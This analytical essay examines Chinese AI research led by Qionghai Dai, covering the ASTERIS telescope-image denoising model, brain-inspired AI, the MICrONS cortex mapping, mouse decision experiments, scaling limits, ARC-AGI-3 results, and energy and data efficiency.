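Training is the least convincing explanation, because Chinese universities educate a large share of the world's AI researchers. Many of those researchers have gone on to study or work in the United States. Andrew Yao, whose undergraduate class at Tsinghua has supplied many of China's leading AI specialists, wants more of them to stay in China. In his 2025 *Message From Dean* for Tsinghua University's College of AI, Yao predicts that within five years students will have no reason to consider other top universities, because Tsinghua will do better. He also hopes to have 50 excellent full-time AI professors. His prediction implies that good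 students still had reasons to leave in 2025.

By 2026 the complaint had shifted to the mix of skills. The mathematician E Weinan, who chairs the academic committee of Beijing's AI for Science Institute, said in August that China was short of people who know both AI and a basic science, according to Chen (2026) in *AI for Science Shifts from Efficiency Boost to Systemic Reform of Research*. E said that AI specialists lead many current projects, but that the valuable questions should come from scientists in the relevant field. Dai's center has tried to address this by forming 12 interdisciplinary research groups. It also gives young faculty individual advisers, who help with research, career plans and personal difficulties.

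### A model for deep-space images

AI for Science means using AI to make scientific discoveries or to improve the instruments and methods of research. It differs from the basic research Dai called for in 2023, which was research into AI itself. For example, using AI to sharpen telescope images advances astronomy but doesn't necessarily change the foundations of AI.

Dai has recently given AI for science more prominence, making it the subject of his May 2026 keynote at Tsinghua. Seven weeks later, Xi called for AI to empower scientific research, as 科技导报 reported. The *简报 2026年5月刊* (2026) gives only the keynote's title, so the work of Dai's laboratory is the best guide to what he means.

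The clearest example is ASTERIS, a model for finding faint objects in telescope images. Guo, Zhang and colleagues presented it in *Deeper detection limits in astronomical imaging using self-supervised spatiotemporal denoising*, published in *Science* in February 2026. The paper's three corresponding authors are Dai, the astronomer Cai Zheng and the engineer Wu Jiamin.

Astronomers usually take several exposures of the same patch of sky and average them. The signal stays the same while random noise partly cancels, so M exposures improve the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of √M. Detecting objects one magnitude fainter, or about 2.5 times dimmer, therefore takes 2.5², or roughly 6.3, times as much exposure time. For the Webb telescope, going from magnitude 31 to 32 in one filter would lengthen an observation from four days to about a month.

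The √M rule assumes that the noise in each pixel is independent of the noise everywhere else. In real images, neighbouring pixels and successive exposures share some noise. A network can learn these patterns and remove more noise than averaging does.

Normally such a network would need pairs of noisy and clean images, but nobody has a clean picture of the faintest objects in the sky. ASTERIS gets round this by learning from noisy images alone. The team took 16 exposures of the same field and split them into two sets of eight. The network received one set and tried to predict the other. Suppose the true brightness of a pixel is s, the input is x and the target is y = s + n, where the noise n averages zero and is independent of x. The expected squared error of the network's guess f(x) is then

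E[(f(x) − y)²] = E[(f(x) − s)²] + E[n²].

The network can't reduce the last term, because the input contains no information about the target's noise. It can reduce the error only by moving its output closer to s, so training against a noisy target has the same effect as training against the clean image. The idea comes from Noise2Noise, an earlier method for single images. ASTERIS extends it to a stack of exposures and adds a second measure of error that compares the exposures one by one.

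The network processes only the faint parts of the picture. The software sets aside anything brighter than three times the typical noise and puts it back afterwards. Training took about 26 hours. The finished model needs eight exposures and no reference image, and on four GPUs it cleans a stack of 1,650 × 1,650 pixels in 18 seconds.

To test ASTERIS, the team added 50,000 artificial stars to real backgrounds. ASTERIS could still find 90% of them at one magnitude fainter than averaging could, whereas Noise2Noise gained only 0.1 magnitude. In a harder test on real sky, the team averaged 168 exposures of a crowded field, found 168 objects and used these as the correct answer. With only eight exposures, averaging recovered 50 of the objects and ASTERIS recovered 93. That is a large gain, but ASTERIS still missed 75 objects that a longer observation would have shown.

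The team then looked for very early galaxies in one of Webb's deepest fields. Hydrogen between galaxies absorbs ultraviolet light with wavelengths below 0.12 micrometres, and the expansion of the universe stretches that cutoff by a factor of 1 + z, where z is the redshift. At z = 9 the cutoff is about 1.2 micrometres, so a galaxy at that redshift vanishes from images taken at shorter wavelengths. ASTERIS produced 162 candidates at about this redshift or higher, three times as many as earlier searches, and three quarters of them were new.

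The new galaxies are still candidates, because a nearer galaxy with a similar drop in its light can look like a distant one in a noisy image. In one case the cleaner image exposed such a mistake, and the estimated redshift fell from 9.45 to 2.08. ASTERIS also recovered every galaxy in the field that astronomers had already confirmed by measuring its spectrum. But the new candidates imply more faint early galaxies than theory predicts. Either the theory needs changing or some of the candidates are wrong, and astronomers can only find out which by measuring the candidates' spectra.

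The method also has a narrow range of use. The Webb-trained model produced false objects when the team applied it to images from the Subaru telescope in Hawaii, so they had to train a new one. Using copies of the same exposure to make up the required number also led to more false detections, because copies share their noise.

UDMT, the animal-tracking method from Dai's group, also works without labelled examples, which are slow to make by hand and vary from person to person. In both projects, people choose the research question and use AI to improve the observations.

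### General models as discoverers

A general model can do more of the work itself. The 2023 文汇报 article that carried Dai's remarks on emergence opened with a story about the mathematician Terence Tao, who had supposedly given a large model five problems and seen it prove them all. The newspaper concluded that even mathematicians admired such models. Models at the time were far from being able to do this reliably. In 2026, however, general models proved theorems that mathematicians had been trying to prove for decades. They have also begun to make discoveries in biology, but these are more tentative because researchers still have to determine in the laboratory what a newly found molecule does.

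Andrew Yao told the World AI Conference in July 2026 that applying AI to almost any field could bring surprising results, but that this easy period would not last. AI will raise the standard for publishable results, according to the report in 中国新闻周刊's *知名院士，发出警醒* (2026). Yao thinks the important question is how people and AI can work as a team. He also thinks that even Tsinghua and MIT could fall behind if they adapt slowly. If he is right, a laboratory that only builds tools for its own instruments may find that its rivals can get similar tools from a general model in an afternoon.

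E Weinan wants to go further and rebuild the research system. In the plan E described in August, scientists would share a platform that combines computing power, simulations, databases of scientific knowledge and automated laboratories. A researcher with a clear question could then run a whole study without owning a large laboratory. E also argued that hard problems in basic science need models with a new architecture, and that developers cannot solve them by adding scientific abilities to general models piece by piece.

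That last claim was already doubtful when E made it, and the results in mathematics contradict it. E's institute is building the alternative, so E has a stake in the argument. The claim is more plausible for sciences that depend on measurements. A language model cannot account for the noise in a particular telescope's detector without being given the data, and ASTERIS had to learn even the difference between two telescopes from scratch. But a general model could write and train a program like ASTERIS, so the choice between general and purpose-built systems is less stark than E suggests. According to 中国发展研究基金会, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory expects the two to merge and regards scientific discovery as the ultimate test of AI.

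E's case for shared laboratories is stronger because checking results is becoming the slow part of research. A computer can quickly verify a formal proof, however the author arrived at it, but confirming each of the 162 galaxy candidates requires time on a telescope that astronomers around the world compete to use.

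## Brain science as a route beyond scaling

Dai also expects science to help AI. At the Shanghai conference in July 2023, he said that biologically inspired intelligence would bring a fundamental breakthrough in algorithms, and that combining biological mechanisms with the strengths of machines would create a new kind of AI. 文汇报 also reports that he expected AI centred on "cognitive intelligence" to get under way in about ten years, around 2033, and to take the age of AI into a new stage. The article doesn't define "cognitive intelligence".

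The argument behind this is that the brain does complex work on 20 to 30 watts, about as much as a light bulb, and that current AI borrows only a little from biology. On this view, better microscopes will reveal how circuits of neurons compute, and engineers will turn those mechanisms into new algorithms.

Dai doesn't set out all four steps in any of the press reports, and the 文汇报 reporter added the wattage. In his July 2025 keynote he said that "the advancement of neuroscience heavily relies on the development of microscopic imaging technologies", according to China Daily. *From Brain Science to Artificial Intelligence*, a 2020 paper he wrote with Fan, Fang and other colleagues, gives the fullest version. It proposes using new imaging technology to chart the brain's changing connections, then building a new theory of AI on the results.

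The last step is the weakest, because a microscope can show what neurons do without showing why it works or whether a computer should do the same. The brain's low power use doesn't support this step either, since it may come from the physics of living cells rather than from a better algorithm.

### Three meanings of "brain-inspired"

People call three different things brain-inspired: networks loosely modelled on neurons, hardware that imitates nerve impulses, and algorithms derived from measured circuits.

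Nearly all modern AI is a network loosely modelled on neurons. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) recounts how Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the neuron in 1943 as a device that is either on or off. Their unit adds up its inputs and switches on if the total reaches a threshold. Units in today's networks still add up their inputs, but use a smoother function in place of the switch. *China AI Brain Research*, from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, calls such AI brain-inspired "by default". CSET also describes more ambitious work that aims at human skills, such as intuition or causal reasoning, without modelling in detail how the brain produces them.

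Hardware that imitates nerve impulses goes back to the American engineer Carver Mead, whom China Daily's *Zhang Xu* (2023) credits with the idea of brain-like intelligence in the late 1980s. Its artificial neurons, called spiking neurons, build up a charge V over time:

V(t+1) = λV(t) + I(t)

Here I is the input and λ is the share of the charge that remains after each step. With λ = 0.9, a steady input of 0.4 and a threshold of 1, the charge goes from 0.4 to 0.76 to 1.08, so the neuron fires at the third step and resets. A neuron does not fire without input, which saves energy. Wukong, the largest Chinese example that 汪黄宁 describes in a popular science magazine, has over two billion such neurons, compared with about 86 billion neurons in the human brain.

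Dai's argument depends on deriving algorithms from measured brain circuits. Engineers can make networks of simple units, or chips with spiking neurons, from decades-old textbook models. Better microscopes improve AI only if real brain circuits contain a method that engineers haven't already thought of.

Chinese researchers often treat models of brain structure, models of brain function and hardware as parts of one field, as 杨, 申 and colleagues do in their review *脑启发的人工智能研究进展与展望*. Dai's research center does something similar. In May 2026, Dai co-hosted a lecture by Zhang Yi of Sichuan University, who wants to build networks from neurons, columns and regions that change continuously over time. The center's newsletter describes the design as inspired by how the brain works but mentions no particular circuit or test results.

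### Cats and somersaults

In the same keynote, Dai said that computer vision is modeled on the visual system of cats, not humans. He thought this was why it could locate and identify things but struggled with complicated problems and fell short of human understanding.

The ancestry is real. In work that began in 1959, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded single neurons in the visual cortex of cats. Some cells responded to an edge at one angle in one place, and others still responded when the edge moved a little. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built a network with alternating layers of both types, and in 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues trained a related network to read handwritten digits. Such a convolutional network slides a small table of weights over the image and computes

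yᵢⱼ = Σₐ Σᵦ wₐᵦ xᵢ₊ₐ,ⱼ₊ᵦ

at each position. If the table holds only −1 and 1, side by side, the output is zero where neighbouring pixels are equally bright and large at a vertical edge.

But starting from cat vision doesn't explain the limits of computer vision. Hubel and Wiesel later found similar cells in monkeys, whose vision is much closer to ours, so engineers who started from monkeys would probably have arrived at the same design. By 2025, engineers had also abandoned much of the biology. A convolutional network uses identical weights at every position, and the brain has no known way of copying weights this way. Many newer vision models are transformers, which divide the image into patches and relate them through attention.

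This history is Dai's best precedent, because a measurement in an animal led to an algorithm that engineers used for decades. But progress was slow. Fukushima's network came 21 years after the first recordings, and another 32 years passed before a convolutional network made the method famous by winning the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012. Hubel and Wiesel also worked with single electrodes. Engineers took a simple idea from their work, and it's not obvious that a complete wiring diagram of the cat's cortex would have helped.

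Dai's other example was a humanoid robot that could do a somersault but couldn't handle a table with obstacles in the way. The somersault is easier than it looks because it mostly requires the robot to control its own body, which engineers can simulate well. They can train the control program on millions of simulated attempts, and the robot can then repeat much the same movement on a flat floor. To put a cup on a crowded table, the robot has to find a free space, steer its arm around the other objects and adjust its grip, and the arrangement is different every time.

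The video is evidence about one robot in 2025. That summer, a team from the Chinese Academy of Sciences used cameras and laser ranging to give a humanoid called Loong Pro a three-dimensional map of the occupied space around it, as Song and Zhao (2025) describe in *Researchers Power "Loong Pro" Humanoid Robot with Advanced 3D Navigation Technology*. The map helps the robot walk around obstacles, which is easier than reaching around them. In their January 2026 review, *仿生智能机器人技术*, 董, 周 and colleagues report significant progress in how humanoid and dog-like robots perceive, decide and keep learning. They credit imitation of demonstrations, learned models of the surroundings, and large models that handle several kinds of data. Although the robots' shapes are based on animals, these methods come mainly from machine learning.

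### Mapping a cubic millimetre of cortex

The 2023 文汇报 article describes one attempt to use microscopy of the brain to develop algorithms. In 2016 the United States launched MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks), a programme to map every circuit in a cubic millimetre of rodent cortex. Researchers would record the activity and connections of 100,000 neurons and use them to develop new AI models. The passage is in the reporter's voice, so Dai may not have brought up the programme himself.

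*Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, published by Bae, Baptiste and colleagues in April 2025, reports the main results of a study of a single mouse by three institutions. At Baylor College of Medicine, the mouse watched film clips and artificial patterns while a microscope recorded its visual cortex. Its neurons contained a protein that glows when calcium rises in an active cell, and the team recorded about 76,000 neurons in 14 scans.

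The Allen Institute then cut the same piece of brain into nearly 28,000 slices, each about 40 nanometres thick. People watched the cutting machine around the clock for 12 days, ready to stop it if it risked losing several slices in a row. Five electron microscopes took six months to photograph the slices. At Princeton, convolutional networks traced the neurons from one slice to the next, and people corrected a subset of the results.

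The map contains more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses, the junctions between neurons. Researchers used it to help classify cells and to test an old idea that neurons which respond to similar things tend to connect with each other. In *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025) found that this pattern holds across layers and visual areas.

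These findings matter to neuroscience, but none of them is a learning algorithm, and no widely used AI algorithm has come from MICrONS. So far the programme has gained more from AI than it has contributed. Researchers used AI to trace the neurons, and they also trained a neural network to predict how the mouse's cells respond to video, as *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* describes.

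One obstacle is that a wiring diagram is a still picture. Learning changes the strength w of a synapse step by step,

w(t+1) = w(t) + Δw,

and a new algorithm would need the rule that determines Δw. A map made after death gives at best a rough idea of w at one moment, and many different rules could have led to it. MICrONS is also young by the standard of the cat experiments, and its data are public, so an algorithm may still come from it.

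### What Dai's microscopes record

Dai's group builds instruments for watching living tissue. *Qionghai Dai* (2024), a conference biography, describes systems that observe several scales at once, from the parts of a cell up to whole organs. According to Shanghai Jiao Tong University's notice of a lecture he gave in December 2020, Dai hoped such instruments would let him observe neural connections on the scale of millions and use those connections to create new methods of neural computing.

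In a recent study of anaesthetised mice, his group used a system called CODE and found that some neurons were more active when the overall electrical signal went quiet. CODE places a transparent sheet of electrodes on the cortex, so a wide-field microscope can record calcium signals at the same time. The electrodes are fast but mix the signals of many cells. The microscope separates individual neurons, but a calcium signal rises and fades much more slowly than a nerve impulse.

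The study is useful for understanding anaesthesia, but an unconscious mouse isn't solving problems, so the experiment can't show how a brain reasons. CODE also doesn't show which neurons connect to each other, and the roughly ten thousand neurons it records are about a thousandth of those in a mouse's cortex.

A different Chinese group has come closer to supporting Dai's argument. In October 2026, Xu Ninglong's team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences published an experiment on awake mice making decisions, as 郑浩威 (2026) reports in *为AI发展带来新启示，我国科学家破解大脑决策"微观密码"*. A mouse heard a tone and chose left or right depending on whether the tone was high or low. The boundary between high and low sometimes moved without warning, so that the same tone called for the opposite choice. The mouse had to work out the new boundary from the drops of water it received for correct answers.

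The team recorded activity in two parts of the same neuron, the cell body and a long branch called the apical dendrite. The dendrite mainly carried information about the rule the mouse had inferred, while the cell body mainly carried information about the sound. When the team suppressed the dendrites, the cell bodies' signal for the choice became much weaker, so the dendrites were helping to produce the decision. The activity data released by MICrONS could not have shown this, because they cover only cell bodies.

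Artificial units usually have no separate parts. The broadcaster 央视网 (2026), in *我国科学家破解大脑灵活决策之谜*, suggested that adding this mechanism could let AI learn new rules from a few examples, but the experiment doesn't show that. If f is the pitch of the tone and b is the current boundary, the correct choice depends only on whether f − b is positive. An ordinary artificial unit can compute this once it has b. The hard part is inferring b from a few rewards, and the experiment shows where the neuron represents the rule but not how the mouse found it.

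More complex neurons might still allow smaller networks. The South China Morning Post reported on a model by Li Guoqi and Xu Bo of the Chinese Academy of Sciences that gives each neuron more internal detail, as an alternative to ever-bigger networks. But a more detailed neuron takes more computation to simulate, so a smaller network doesn't necessarily need less computation overall.

### Whether scaling has run out

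Brain science would matter more to AI if scaling had stopped working. Li Guojie, a computer scientist and fellow member of Dai's academy, thought scaling might be close to its limit. In *智能计算技术的历史性突破与巨大挑战*, Li (2025) wrote that gains from pre-training were slowing and quoted OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's warning that usable new data were almost exhausted. Li still expected scaling to continue for some years, noting that people had long predicted the end of Moore's law too, but companies kept finding ways to extend it.

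There is a mathematical reason to expect diminishing returns. The 2020 paper on scaling laws that Li cites, by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, found that a model's prediction error L falls with the training computation C roughly as

L ∝ C^(−0.05).

Ten times the computation therefore lowers the error by only about 11%. Under the formula, progress never stops, but each further improvement of that size takes ten times as much computation as the one before. Developers can partly avoid this by improving their methods or by letting a model compute for longer before it answers, which Li also discussed.

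Li was lukewarm about the brain as an alternative. He thought it might offer a shortcut, since evolution has produced no other organ with advanced intelligence. But he saw little obvious progress in recent brain-inspired research, and he warned that too much attention to biological detail could mislead AI researchers. He still wanted researchers to learn from the brain's low power use and to combine AI's statistical strengths with the human ability to form theories.

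Since then, models have improved enormously without new brain science. One of the best tests is ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, in which the player has to explore, discover the goal and plan. People can solve all the games, but leading models scored under 1% when the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September the model scored 62.7% on the standard setup, in which it carries forward only the notes it selects. It scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has since reached 100%, again with an adapter, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*.

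Memory makes a large difference to these scores. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described the same effect in an earlier model. The results are therefore not a clean test of scaling, which means making a model larger while keeping the same basic method. They do show that AI could get much better at reasoning without new measurements of the brain.

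Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of large models, called Astra impressive but expected it to have trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he also felt vindicated because the model wrote out the rules of the games in symbols, an approach he had promoted for years. That approach, which may be what earlier models lacked, did not come from microscope studies of the brain.

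Dai's ten-year forecast is hard to judge without a definition of cognitive intelligence. If the term means systems that can understand a new situation and reason about it, they arrived well before 2033, but if it means systems whose algorithms come from the brain, there is little sign of them yet.

### Energy, data and physical skill

The brain still has an advantage in energy use, running on 20 watts, or about 175 kWh a year. 汪黄宁 writes that training a leading model takes as much energy as a brain uses in several hundred years, but this estimate is probably far too low for the largest models. If 100,000 processors draw 1 kW each, they use more energy in an hour than a brain uses in 500 years, and training can last for weeks.

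But developers train a model once and share it among millions of people. The brain uses 20 watt-hours in an hour of thought. If a model does the same work in 30 seconds on a server that draws 1 kW, it uses about 8 watt-hours. The case for copying the brain's energy use is therefore stronger for training than for everyday use, and it supports new hardware at least as much as new algorithms. Dai's light-based chips are meant to save energy without copying the brain.

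The brain also learns from less data. 央视网 says AI needs at least ten thousand times as much training as a person for language and image recognition. This is plausible for language. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 220 million in 20 years, whereas DeepSeek-V3 trained on nearly 15 trillion tokens. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the model learns far more facts than any person, but a child becomes fluent with a tiny fraction of that much language. But once trained, a model can learn quickly. Astra worked out unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people, the kind of flexibility 央视网 hoped to get from dendrites.

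Dai's case is strongest for physical skill. The internet supplies trillions of words but few records of the forces a hand applies when it grips a cup. A robot has to collect much of that data through slow trials that can break things, and simulation is less reliable for tasks involving friction and soft materials than for movements like a somersault. A foal can stand within hours of birth, so evolution must have built much of the skill into its nervous system. If neuroscientists could identify the circuits responsible, engineers might be able to build something similar into a robot from the start. They would still have to show that such a robot learns faster than one trained on more demonstrations.
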